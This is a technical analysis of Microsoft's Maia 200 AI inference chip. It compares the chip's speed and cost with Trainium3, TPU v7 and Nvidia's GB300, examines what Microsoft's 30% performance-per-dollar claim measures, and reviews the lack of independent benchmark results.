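A four-bit weight occupies half a byte. With the peak figures from Microsoft's table, the critical batch size is 0.5 × 10,145 ÷ (2 × 7) = 362 on Maia 200 and 0.5 × 2,517 ÷ (2 × 4.9) = 128 on Trainium3. (The throughput is in TFLOPS and the bandwidth in TB/s, so the trillions cancel.) For the 200-billion-weight model, the step times are:

| Batch size | Maia 200 (ms) | Trainium3 (ms) | Maia 200's lead |
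|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 20.4 | 1.43 |
| 128 | 14.3 | 20.4 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 31.8 | 2.2 |
| 270 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 3.0 |
| 362 | 14.3 | 57.5 | 4.03 |
| 512 | 20.2 | 81.4 | 4.03 |

Up to a batch of 128, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so Maia 200's lead equals the bandwidth ratio. Between 128 and 362, each added user slows Trainium3 but not Maia 200. Above 362, arithmetic limits both chips, and Maia 200 has its full fourfold lead. Near a batch of 270, the lead matches the factor of three that Guthrie claimed, probably by coincidence.

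The last rows apply only if the activations, as well as the weights, are four-bit. With eight-bit activations, Maia 200's peak is probably 5,072 TFLOPS, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of 181 and the lead never exceeds 2.02. At small batches, the activation format doesn't affect the lead.

The table also shows why Microsoft can slow the arithmetic units on chips that only generate tokens. At a batch size of 181, Maia 200 could run them at half speed and, in this model, still finish each step in 14.3 milliseconds.

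Users wait for both prefill and decode, so Maia 200's overall lead depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. If one user sends 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back, Maia 200 takes 7.2 seconds and Trainium3 takes 10.5, a ratio of 1.46. If each chip generates answers for 100 users at once, decode time per request falls to a hundredth, and prefill becomes a much larger share of the total. Each request then occupies Maia 200 for about 150 milliseconds and Trainium3 for about 420, a ratio of 2.8. With 100 users and answers of 8,000 tokens, the ratio falls to 1.6.

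### Eight-bit weights on Maia 200 and TPU v7

In FP8 each weight takes up one byte, but Maia 200's peak is half as high, so its critical batch size is still 362. TPU v7's is 1 × 4,614 ÷ (2 × 7.4) = 312. The 200-billion-weight model is too big for the TPU's memory in FP8, so these step times are for a 100-billion-weight model.

| Batch size | Maia 200 (ms) | TPU v7 (ms) | Maia 200's speed relative to the TPU |
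|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| 312 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| 330 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 1.00 |
| 362 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 1.10 |
| 512 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 1.10 |

Maia 200 is about 5% slower than the TPU until the batch size reaches roughly 330, and at most 10% faster beyond that. A customer with small batches would get slightly faster answers from the TPU if both chips performed to specification.

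Microsoft's August paper gives Maia 200's memory bandwidth as 7 TB/s in one place and 7 TiB/s in another. The second figure is 10% higher, which would more than close the 5% gap and put Maia 200 ahead. The first is almost certainly right, because the ridge points in the same paper are consistent only with 7 TB/s.

### How close do real systems get?

Both examples assume that the chip reads only weights, uses every weight for every token, works alone, and reaches its full bandwidth and peak throughput.

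The last assumption is the least realistic. In Microsoft's tests, Maia 200 reached at most 56% of its peak bandwidth, or 3.9 TB/s, when memory was the limit. Trainium3 would match that at 80% of its own peak, which would eliminate Maia 200's 1.43-fold lead. The test may understate Maia 200's performance, though. Microsoft attributes the result to the small size of the matrices, which it measured one at a time. Software running a whole model could fetch the next matrix before it is needed. For Nvidia's H100 GPU, Erdil assumes 75% of peak bandwidth and 70% of peak arithmetic throughput.

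Whole systems usually fall well short of the roofline. According to *Inference Arithmetic*, systems running the 70-billion-weight Llama model in a public benchmark achieved 20–50% of their theoretical throughput.

Single-user speed can fall even further short. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a server of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs has a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s, which would allow about 1,500 tokens per second for one user of the model GLM-5 in FP8. TileRT, which SemiAnalysis describes as built specifically for single-user speed, reached 494 tokens per second, and the best conventional software reached 136 in the same format. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays, such as the time a GPU takes to start and synchronise thousands of small programs. Adding FLOPS or bandwidth doesn't shorten these delays.

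### The KV cache

The KV cache stores two sets of numbers, the keys and values, for each earlier token so the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read it for every new token.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model Microsoft tested, each of the 28 layers stores four keys and four values per token. Each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, so the key-value cache grows by 2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes per token and reaches 0.94 gigabytes for a conversation of 16,384 tokens. The weights take up 14.1 gigabytes, so the caches of 15 such conversations require as much reading as the weights.

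Batching lets a chip read the weights once for many users, but it doesn't reduce KV cache reads, because each conversation has its own cache. Long conversations can therefore keep token generation limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

In the 200-billion-weight model, each extra conversation adds 400 billion operations to a step. Maia 200 can do those in 39 microseconds, and in that time it can read 0.28 gigabytes. If each conversation's cache is larger than that, reading it takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding conversations never makes arithmetic the limit. On Trainium3 the threshold is 0.78 gigabytes. Above that size, Maia 200 remains 1.43 times as fast as Trainium3 however many conversations share the step, as long as both chips serve the same number. The TPU likewise keeps its 5% lead in the FP8 example once each cache exceeds 0.32 gigabytes.

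Coding agents are an extreme case. SemiAnalysis recorded real coding sessions for a benchmark and found a median input of 140,000 tokens, about 99% of which a system could ideally reuse from earlier requests. That leaves very little prefill, where Maia 200's arithmetic would help, but each decode step still has to read the cache for the whole input, which would take up 8 gigabytes at Qwen's rate.

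Some models are exceptions. DeepSeek-V3 stores compressed keys and values, which greatly shrinks the cache but, by Erdil's account, quadruples the arithmetic in attention. Erdil expects arithmetic to limit how fast such models generate tokens in long conversations, so a chip's peak throughput would matter more for them, at least in the number format they use for attention.

### Mixture-of-experts models

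Mixture-of-experts models generate tokens quickly for a single user because the chip reads only the weights each token needs. GLM-5's 744 billion weights take up about 372 gigabytes at four bits each, but according to SemiAnalysis, the model uses only 21 gigabytes of them for one token.

In a batch, different tokens need different sub-networks, or experts, and the chip soon has to read nearly all of them. Erdil estimates the share, assuming that tokens choose experts at random:

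share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here b is the batch size, and one in every s experts is active for each token. If s is 16, a single token activates 6% of the experts, a batch of 16 activates 64%, and a batch of 64 activates 98%.

At a batch of 64, the chip reads almost the whole model but does only a sixteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. If the experts held all the weights, the critical batch sizes would be 16 times as high, about 5,800 on Maia 200 and 2,050 on Trainium3. Memory bandwidth would still limit both chips when processing a single 2,000-token prompt. Operators therefore need much larger batches with these mixture-of-experts models than with conventional ones to benefit from Maia 200's FP4 peak.

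### Limits on response time

Large batches also slow the response each user gets. In one SemiAnalysis example, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut total output per GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. An operator who promises fast answers has to use small batches, where bandwidth matters most.

Microsoft's target is 20 to 30 milliseconds per token. Trainium3 needs 20.4 milliseconds just to read the 100-gigabyte model, so a single chip can't meet the 20-millisecond limit, while a single Maia 200 can. Both can meet the 30-millisecond limit, so the comparison then depends on how many conversations each chip can serve. Suppose each conversation has a cache of 1 gigabyte, about what Qwen needs for 16,384 tokens.

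| Chips sharing one copy of the model | Conversations on Maia 200 | Conversations on Trainium3 | Maia 200's lead in total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1,580 | 1,052 | 1.5 |

On one chip, the weights leave 116 gigabytes free on Maia 200 but 44 on Trainium3, so Maia 200's larger HBM capacity adds to its lead. Across eight chips, the weights take up a small part of the total memory, and the lead falls almost to the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidths. Arithmetic speed doesn't limit token generation in any of these cases.

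Operators can use more of the chip's arithmetic capacity through speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If the large model checks five tokens per conversation, about 72 conversations are enough to reach Maia 200's critical batch size of 362, as long as their caches are small. Erdil estimates that the technique increases throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B on H100s at the same cost per token. The gain is smaller when more predictions are wrong, because the chip discards the tokens that follow a wrong one.

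### Splitting a model over several chips

Serving one copy of a large language model takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory per server, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), so operators often have to split a model over several chips anyway. Splitting also speeds up decode, because each chip reads only its share of the weights, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil adds the time for these exchanges to the roofline formula:

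step time = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + the larger of the memory and arithmetic times

With eight chips, the reading time for the 100-gigabyte model falls to 1.8 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 2.6 on Trainium3. If the model has 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, and each exchange takes 4 microseconds, the exchanges add 1.3 milliseconds. The 4-microsecond figure is Microsoft's estimate of the longest delay for a small message through Maia 200's switches. If Amazon's links took equally long, the added time would shrink Maia 200's speed advantage from 1.43 times to 1.25 times. Adding more chips eventually slows token generation. In the simpler version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second.

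Ma and Patterson argue that delay matters more than link bandwidth in decode, since the messages are small and frequent. Maia 200's lead over the TPU in link bandwidth therefore matters less. Microsoft's direct connections within each tray should help more, because they avoid the delay of a switch.

Twenty of Maia 200's 28 network ports connect directly to other chips in the same tray, and the other eight lead to switches. A chip can therefore send 1.4 TB/s in total but only 0.4 TB/s beyond its tray. Mixture-of-experts models are the most likely to be slowed by this limit, because a token may need an expert on any chip. ServeTheHome reported that Microsoft showed almost 1.3 TB/s at Hot Chips for an operation that sums results across chips, but at most 655 GB/s when every chip sent different data to every other.

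### What SRAM and the data-movement engines can do

Maia 200 can read its SRAM more than 11 times as fast as its HBM. The chip would generate tokens far faster if a model fitted in SRAM, but it has only 272 megabytes of SRAM. Holding the 100-gigabyte model in SRAM would take 368 chips, though one chip can hold it in HBM. Even a single layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which takes up 466 megabytes in 16 bits, is too large for one chip's SRAM.

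Keeping recently used weights in SRAM wouldn't help much either. The chip uses each weight once per step, for the whole batch, then reads the rest of the model before it needs that weight again for the next token. Permanently storing 0.27% of the weights in SRAM would save only 0.27% of the reading.

According to Ma and Patterson, Cerebras and Groq tried to rely on SRAM alone by filling very large chips with it, but language models became too large to fit and both companies had to add external memory. Cerebras's current system has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about 160 times as much as Maia 200.

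Microsoft uses the SRAM for smaller pieces of data the chip will soon reuse. One part sits inside the tiles, close to the arithmetic units, and the other serves a whole cluster of tiles. Programmers decide what goes where. Dighe and Levin give the example of attention, where the chip can keep partial results in a tile instead of writing them to HBM and reading them back. It can also fetch a block of weights from HBM once and send it to several clusters. Both leave more bandwidth for data that has to come from HBM.

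Separate circuits called DMA engines move data while the arithmetic units work. One set moves data between a tile and its cluster, another between the cluster and HBM, and a third set to and from other chips. Each engine can start as soon as the data it needs is ready, without waiting for a central program. According to Microsoft, a tile's own memory holds enough data for more than 700 clock cycles of work, or about a third of a microsecond, which gives the engines time to deliver the next block.

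These engines are the basis for Microsoft's launch claim that Maia 200 keeps large models "fed, fast and highly utilized". They let the chip read data and do arithmetic at the same time, as the roofline formula assumes, but they can't make HBM faster than 7 TB/s. Microsoft's matrix tests suggest that this overlap works well when arithmetic is the limit, but the tests are much weaker evidence that it works well in decode, where the chip depends most on these engines.

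## What is the 30% gain in performance per dollar measured against?

Microsoft compared Maia 200 with the newest hardware in its own data centres, but it does not appear to have said which hardware that was. Nvidia's GB300 is the most likely candidate. Microsoft also hasn't disclosed the models, response times or costs behind the 30% figure.

### Six versions in six months

Microsoft compared Maia 200 with "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today" in its launch post of 26 January 2026. Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, compared it with "current systems" in a post that day, which appears in The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure*. Microsoft refers to "existing systems" on its web page for the chip.

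Two days later, Nadella also changed the measure, claiming an improvement of over 30% in total cost of ownership (TCO) on the 28 January earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft switched to tokens per dollar on the 29 April call (Microsoft, 2026) and had returned to performance per dollar by the 29 July call (Microsoft, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Place | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
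| 26 January | launch post | "30% better performance per dollar" | "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today" |
| 26 January | Nadella's post | 30% better performance per dollar | "current systems" |
| undated | web page | "30% better performance per dollar" | "existing systems" |
| 28 January | earnings call | "over 30% improved TCO" | "the latest generation hardware in our fleet" |
| 29 April | earnings call | "over 30% improved tokens per dollar" | "the latest silicon in our fleet" |
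| 29 July | earnings call | "30% better performance per dollar" | "the latest-generation hardware in our fleet" |

The April version is the most informative because it says Microsoft was counting tokens, which are output. "Performance" could have meant peak arithmetic, and on the January call Nadella gave the TCO figure in the same sentence as the chip's "10+ petaFLOPS". If all six versions come from one calculation, it probably measured tokens per dollar.

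Nadella also told investors in January that the key metric Microsoft optimizes for is "tokens per watt per dollar". Taken literally, this can't be the measure behind the 30%. A system twice as large would produce twice the tokens but use twice the power and cost twice as much, so it would score half as high. The metric also counts electricity twice, since TCO already includes it. Nadella explained that it comes down to raising utilization and lowering TCO, so it is better understood as two goals than as a formula.

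### 30% more output or 30% lower cost?

A chip that produces 30% more tokens per dollar cuts the cost of each token by 23%. If a dollar used to buy 100 tokens and now buys 130, each token costs 100/130 of what it did. To cut the cost of a token by 30%, a dollar would have to buy 100/0.7 ≈ 143 tokens, a gain of 43%.

| What "30%" describes | Change in tokens per dollar | Change in cost per token |
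|---|---|---|
| tokens per dollar | +30% | −23% |
| cost per token | +43% | −30% |
| cost of owning one chip | depends on the chip's speed | depends on the chip's speed |

The January phrase "over 30% improved TCO" fits either of the last two rows. TCO normally doesn't account for how much work the equipment does, so a chip with a 30% lower TCO that is also 30% slower has the same performance per dollar.

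The January and April claims could both be literally true. Suppose Maia 200 costs 31% less to own than the baseline chip and runs at 90% of its speed. Its TCO would then be "over 30%" better, and it would produce 0.90 ÷ 0.69 = 1.30 times as many tokens per dollar. But Nadella may have used "TCO" loosely to mean cost per token or performance per dollar.

A company's total saving also depends on how much of its work runs on the chip. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s new AI silicon is here* (2026) suggested that Maia 200 could "drastically reduce" OpenAI's operating costs. If Maia 200 produced a fifth of OpenAI's tokens and baseline hardware produced the rest, a 23% saving on that fifth would lower the total cost of producing tokens by less than 5%. OpenAI would benefit only if Microsoft passed the saving on.

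### Which hardware is the baseline?

In October 2025, three months before launching Maia 200, Microsoft told investors that it had deployed the first large-scale cluster of Nvidia's GB300, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The next generation, Vera Rubin, had still not reached Microsoft's data centres in July 2026, when Microsoft said it would be among the first cloud providers to deploy it. The GB300 therefore fits the description "latest generation hardware in our fleet" well.

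It could also describe the GB200, which is a Blackwell product too and might have been used by someone counting by generation. It could describe one of the AMD chips Microsoft buys. The baseline could also be an average over several recent systems, which would fit the plural in "existing systems". Microsoft hasn't confirmed which baseline it used, so the GB300 remains an inference.

If the baseline is the GB300, Microsoft chose a demanding comparison, because new hardware usually produces more tokens per dollar than old hardware, although an old chip that is already paid for can be cheap to run. In their technical post, Dighe and Levin made the broader claim that Maia 200 has the best performance per dollar of any inference system deployed in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but they gave no figure. Maia 200's lead over the second-best system could be smaller than 30% if that system isn't the newest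 one.

Several press reports named the wrong baseline. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026), for example, gave it as "the original Maia chip". That chip, Maia 100, dates from 2023, and Microsoft has installed newer hardware since, so it can't be the latest generation in the fleet. The mistake makes the claim look weaker than it is, because a 30% improvement over a chip more than two years old would be modest.

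The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* wrongly has Microsoft claiming better performance per dollar than Amazon and Google, which combines the cost claim with the two comparisons of peak specifications. The article reports those comparisons correctly. Windows Central gave the baseline as the "previous generation" of Microsoft's hardware, then used the correct wording further down. "Previous generation" suggests hardware that Microsoft has already replaced, but Microsoft was still buying Nvidia's and AMD's latest chips.

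### Why did the figure stay at 30%?

Microsoft gave practically the same figure in January, April and July, while its data centres changed a great deal. It reported adding about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the three quarters those calls covered. It also reported large software improvements:

| Earnings call | Reported increase in throughput | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 30% per GPU | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |
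| January 2026 | 50% | OpenAI models that power Microsoft's Copilots |
| April 2026 | 40% | most-used models across Copilot |
| July 2026 | fourfold since the start of the year | Copilot workloads |

These increases are at least as large as the advantage Microsoft claims for Maia 200. If software made the baseline GPUs 40% faster but left Maia 200's speed unchanged, a 30% lead in performance per dollar would become a 7% deficit (1.30 ÷ 1.40 = 0.93). The July claim was up to date only if Maia 200 had improved about as much as the baseline.

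That is quite possible. Some software improvements, such as reusing earlier results or grouping requests more efficiently, help on any chip, and Microsoft had spent six more months working on Maia 200's own software. The baseline generation may also have stayed the same, if the new capacity was largely more GB300s. But Microsoft may have repeated its January result without measuring again. The nearly identical wording is consistent with either explanation.

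Costs also changed. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that the quarter's $41 billion of capital expenditure partly reflected higher component prices. A rise in memory prices, for example, would change the two systems' relative performance per dollar unless memory made up the same share of both systems' costs. A cost comparison therefore needs a purchase date as well as a named baseline.

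Once Vera Rubin racks, or AMD's competing Helios racks, are running in Microsoft's data centres, "the latest-generation hardware in our fleet" will refer to different hardware. The January figure will then no longer support the claim, which will need a new calculation.

### Calculating the cost of a token

To work out performance per dollar, an operator spreads the purchase price over the hardware's working life, adds the other hourly costs and divides the output by the total:

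hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours of use + electricity + hosting + upkeep

tokens per dollar = tokens per hour ÷ hourly cost

The example below uses invented figures for a baseline chip, A, and a cheaper chip, B. Each purchase price includes a share of the server and network. Both chips last five years, or 43,800 hours. Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and space in the data centre costs $0.15 an hour for each kilowatt.

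| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Purchase price per hour | $1.14 | $0.80 |
| Power, including server and cooling | 2 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Electricity per hour | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| Hosting per hour | $0.30 | $0.18 |
| Upkeep per hour | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total cost per hour | $1.74 | $1.20 |
| Tokens per hour | 10 million | 9 million |
| Tokens per dollar | 5.7 million | 7.5 million |
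| Cost per million tokens | 17.4 cents | 13.3 cents |

Chip B is 10% slower, but it costs 69% as much per hour and so produces 30% more tokens per dollar. Its lower purchase price accounts for 34 of the 54 cents saved. The rest comes from lower power use, which reduces the electricity bill and the space the chip needs in a data centre.

In its launch post, Microsoft attributes "significant cost advantages" to Maia 200's network, which runs on standard Ethernet instead of a proprietary system. The chip also has a TDP of 750 watts, whereas heise put the GB200's power draw at around 1.2 kilowatts. Microsoft has not said how much the network or the lower power draw contributes to the 30% gain.

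### How the choice of model changes the result

Maia 200 could be faster or slower than a GB300, depending on the workload. The GB300 rack described by Tom's Hardware works out to 15 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 5 in FP8 per GPU package, and Nvidia's GPUs of this generation have about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The table compares Maia 200 with one of these packages, assuming for simplicity that both chips reach the same share of their limits.

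| What limits speed | Maia 200's speed relative to a GB300 | Relative hourly cost needed for a 30% gain | Gain if Maia 200 costs 69% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic | 0.68 | 52% | −2% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.88 | 67% | 27% |
| FP8 arithmetic | 1.01 | 78% | 47% |

With the same two chips and the same costs, the difference in performance per dollar ranges from a small loss to a 47% gain, depending on the workload. Microsoft would get the best result by testing an eight-bit model with long prompts or large batches, and the worst by testing a model that runs entirely in four bits. Peak FP4 performance is Maia 200's main selling point against Trainium3, but it is also the measure on which Maia 200 compares worst with the GB300.

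The required response time has a similar effect, because fast answers need small batches, and with small batches memory bandwidth limits performance. Maia 200's gain in this example would then be close to 30%. The match with Microsoft's figure proves little, since the 69% is only an assumption.

The table also leaves out how well the chips work in groups. A GB300 rack connects 72 GPU packages through one fast network, while Microsoft links only four Maia 200s directly. This could give the Nvidia system an advantage on a large mixture-of-experts model, but perhaps not on a smaller model that fits on one tray of Maia 200s.

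Maia 200 might have a further advantage over a GPU if the comparison used one of Microsoft's own MAI models. In July the company said it was designing these models together with its chips, and it reported a 40% gain in performance per watt from running them on Maia 200. In the same remarks, Nadella said Maia 200 was "now supporting both OpenAI and MAI models", but he gave only one figure for performance per dollar and did not say which models it was based on.

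Microsoft's purchasing suggests that the advantage varies between workloads. Shrout describes performance per dollar as a core design target for Maia 200, within a fleet that still includes Nvidia and AMD chips. If Maia 200 were 30% better for every job, Microsoft would have a strong reason to use it for all of them. But Microsoft has other reasons to keep buying GPUs, including training, customer demand and the limited supply of any one chip.

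### What Microsoft could count or leave out

Microsoft could obtain very different gains from the same hardware by drawing up the bill differently. These are the results of changing one assumption at a time in the example of chips A and B:

| Change to the example | Chip B's gain in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| none | 30% |
| add $1 billion of design costs, shared by 1 million B chips | 28% |
| add $1 billion of design costs, shared by 250,000 B chips | 21% |
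| replace chip B after four years instead of five | 12% |
| keep chip A busy 80% of the time and chip B 60% | −2% |
| halve chip A's purchase price | −12% |

Design costs belong in the calculation if the question is whether Microsoft should have developed the chip at all, but not if it is whether to install another thousand, because Microsoft has already spent the money. A GPU's price includes a share of Nvidia's design costs either way, so leaving out Microsoft's design costs favours Maia 200. The effect shrinks as Microsoft makes more chips.

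Nvidia charges far more for a GPU than it costs to make, while Microsoft can count its own chip at cost, including whatever it pays its manufacturing and design partners. If half of chip A's price in the example were profit, chip A would produce more tokens per dollar of production cost than chip B. A 30% gain therefore doesn't show that Microsoft designed a more efficient chip than Nvidia did. Microsoft still saves money, because it has to pay Nvidia's price.

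If Microsoft rented out Maia 200, an outside customer might get little of the 30% gain, because Microsoft would presumably add its own profit to the price.

Utilization, the share of time a chip spends on useful work, could favour either Maia 200 or GPUs. Operators can move GPUs between training and inference, or rent them to customers whose software already runs on them. Microsoft built Maia 200 for inference, so it has fewer other uses for the chip when demand is low. Hood credited this kind of flexibility in January, when she said efficiency gains across Microsoft's "fungible fleet" had let it reallocate some capacity to Azure. But she also said demand exceeded supply, and Microsoft has enough inference work of its own to keep many specialised chips busy.

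A chip also produces nothing while it waits to be installed. If it has a five-year life, each idle month wastes 1.7% of its purchase price. Microsoft said at launch that Maia 200 went from first silicon to its first data-centre rack in less than half the time of comparable programmes. That mainly describes development, so it doesn't show that later chips spend less time in storage. For GPUs, Microsoft said in July that it had cut the time from delivery to operation by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the past fiscal year.

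The assumed lifetime matters because companies replace AI hardware quickly. Hood classes GPUs as "short-lived assets", unlike investments that support revenue for 15 years or more. Microsoft presented Maia 300 less than nine months after launching Maia 200. That alone doesn't mean it will retire Maia 200 early, because an older chip is worth running as long as the value of its output exceeds the cost of its electricity, hosting and upkeep.

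Cost per token may make Maia 200 look worse than it is, because it leaves out the income a company loses when it runs out of power for more chips. In the example, one megawatt can run 500 A chips, which produce 5 billion tokens an hour, or 833 B chips, which produce 7.5 billion. Chip B therefore produces 50% more tokens per megawatt, and Microsoft can sell the additional tokens when demand exceeds its supply. This is a good reason for Nadella to put watts and dollars in the same metric, even though the formula doesn't work literally.

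Microsoft's accounts can't be used to check the claim because they don't report Maia 200's costs separately. Microsoft Cloud's quarterly gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was reported as 67% in January, 66% in April and 65% in July, while Microsoft was installing more Maia 200s. Hood attributed the declines to investment in AI and growing use of AI products, and in July also to a larger share of sales from Azure. Efficiency gains offset part of the declines, and Maia 200 may have contributed to those gains.

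### Can the three chips be ranked on cost?

Maia 200 does not appear to have a public price. Microsoft gave none in its launch post or with later versions of the claim. The development kit includes a "cost calculator", but Microsoft describes it as a tool for making code more efficient, which is different from giving a rental price.

Microsoft doesn't need to set a price for Maia 200 because it sells the chip's output. Foundry customers use models such as GPT-5.2, and Copilot customers pay for subscriptions and, increasingly, for usage. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits through usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September 2026. A credit buys a service, whichever chip Microsoft uses to provide it. InfoQ reported in October that Microsoft plans to make Maia the primary inference system for its own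 products, so Microsoft has little need to set an hourly rate.

Amazon and Google rent Trainium3 and TPU v7 to outside customers, so a customer can run a model and divide the bill by the number of tokens to get a price per token. That price would include Amazon's or Google's profit, and large customers can negotiate discounts, so it wouldn't be comparable with Microsoft's internal cost.

Amazon says Decart produces video frames four times as fast on Trainium3 as on GPUs, at half the cost. "Half the cost" could mean per frame, which would give Decart twice as many frames per dollar, or per hour, which would give it eight times as many. Like Microsoft, Amazon didn't name the hardware it compared its chip with.

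Neither number shows that Trainium3 is cheaper than Maia 200, even though both are larger than Microsoft's 1.3. Decart's workload is video, Microsoft's is unknown, and the GPUs in the two comparisons may be from different generations. Decart also pays Amazon's rental price, while Microsoft presumably counts its own costs.

Google claims that its eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of TPU v7. That doesn't show how TPU v7 compares with Maia 200 either. Performance per watt also leaves out the purchase price, the largest cost in the example above.

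Even without prices, we can calculate how much more Maia 200 could cost per hour before it lost its advantage. If two chips reach the same share of their peak speed, their cost per token is equal when their hourly costs have the same ratio as their peak speeds. The table lists these break-even points.

| What limits speed | Break-even cost of Maia 200 if Trainium3 costs $1.00 an hour | Break-even cost of Maia 200 if TPU v7 costs $1.00 an hour |
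|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | $1.43 | $0.95 |
| FP8 arithmetic | $2.02 | $1.10 |
| FP4 arithmetic | $4.03 | no published FP4 peak for TPU v7 |

If Maia 200 cost twice as much per hour as Trainium3, for example, generating answers for a few users at a time would cost more on Maia 200, processing long prompts in FP8 would cost about the same, and processing them in FP4 would cost much less. Against TPU v7, the break-even points are so close together that the hourly costs would largely determine which chip is cheaper to use. In both cases, Maia 200 would produce cheaper tokens if it cost 20% less per hour than a TPU, and more expensive tokens if it cost 20% more.

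## Has anyone outside Microsoft measured Maia 200?

As of December 2026, nobody outside Microsoft seems to have published a measurement of Maia 200's speed, power use or cost per token. SemiAnalysis has tested the rival Trainium3 and TPU v7 chips. For Maia 200, outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's own tests and a series of efficiency claims, the latest of which came with the announcement of Maia 300.

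### How an independent benchmark works

A benchmark standardizes choices that a chipmaker could otherwise make in its own favour. The best-known one is MLPerf Inference. In its stricter division, every entrant runs the same trained models on the same inputs. Entrants may convert a model to a format with fewer bits, but they may not retrain it, and the converted model usually has to keep at least 99% of the original's accuracy.

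An accuracy floor like that would be a serious obstacle for some four-bit models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, for example, R1-Qwen-14B lost almost 13 points on the AIME mathematics problems after plain conversion to MXFP4, while a 99% floor would allow a loss of about half a point. MLPerf doesn't use this model, and very large models lose less, but a company entering an FP4 result there must still meet the accuracy floor, however fast its chip is.

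MLPerf measures throughput under several sets of conditions. In the "offline" test, the system receives all the requests at once and can batch them however is most efficient. In other tests, requests arrive at random times and the system must keep each user's wait below a limit. MLPerf's April 2026 round added an interactive test for the model DeepSeek-R1 with a minimum token rate five times as high, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. A system can do very well offline and much worse when it has to meet a minimum token rate like that.

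InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark formerly called InferenceMAX, measures this trade-off directly. It varies the speed each user gets and plots the chip's total output at each speed as a curve. Dividing the chip's hourly cost by its hourly output gives the cost per token at each point. In SemiAnalysis's example, a GPU's output falls from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second as each user's speed rises. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost 14 cents at the slowest speed and $4.17 at the fastest. Microsoft's claim of 30% better performance per dollar must refer to some point on such a curve, or to an average over several, but Microsoft hasn't said which.

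### The 2026 results

MLPerf Inference v6.0, the April round, included none of the three chips. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) announced a record 24 participating organisations and five newly available processors. But *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (Kim) reports that the accelerators came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. Google last entered a TPU, the older Trillium, in the round published in April 2025. Google Cloud took part in v6.0, but Nvidia lists it among the partners that submitted results on Nvidia's hardware. There is no sign that Microsoft entered Maia 200 in the September round, v6.1, either.

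The v6.0 results do include the GB300, the most likely baseline for the 30% claim. Nvidia connected four GB300 racks (288 GPUs) and produced over 2.4 million tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test, or about 8,300 per GPU, according to daily.dev's *NVIDIA Extreme Co-Design Delivers New MLPerf Inference Records*. If Microsoft published a Maia 200 result on the same test, outsiders could compare the chips' speed on that workload and would need only the costs to check the claim for it.

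MLPerf results would still need to be compared carefully, because entrants pick different tests and system sizes, according to The Decoder. Nvidia promoted results from as many as 288 GPUs, while AMD compared eight-GPU servers and submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1. Intel entered workstation GPUs.

The results also go out of date quickly. Software updates alone made Nvidia's GB300-generation GPUs up to 2.7 times as fast by v6.0, and NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* (2026) reports gains of up to 1.6 times between v6.0 and v6.1. These are Nvidia's best cases, but a comparison with a GB300 from January 2026 could still be badly outdated by the autumn.

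On InferenceX, software can matter more than the chip. These are the fastest results for one user of the model GLM-5, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, as they stood in August:

| System | Software | Format | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| server with eight B200 GPUs | TileRT | FP8 | 340 |
| GB300 rack | conventional, predicting several tokens ahead | NVFP4 | 181 |
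| B300 | conventional, predicting several tokens ahead | FP8 | 114 |

With TileRT, software built for single-user speed, the B200 was three times as fast as the B300 in the same format, even though it is the oldest of the three GPUs. But TileRT could serve only one request at a time. With 12 requests at once, the GB300 rack gave each user 154 tokens per second and processed about 50% more tokens per GPU than the TileRT server. Either system could look better, depending on how fast the answers have to be.

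SemiAnalysis has run tests of this kind on both of the chips Microsoft compares with Maia 200. Ibarra and colleagues report results for TPU v7, and *AWS Challenger* reports results for Trainium3, but neither shows how the chips compare with Maia 200.

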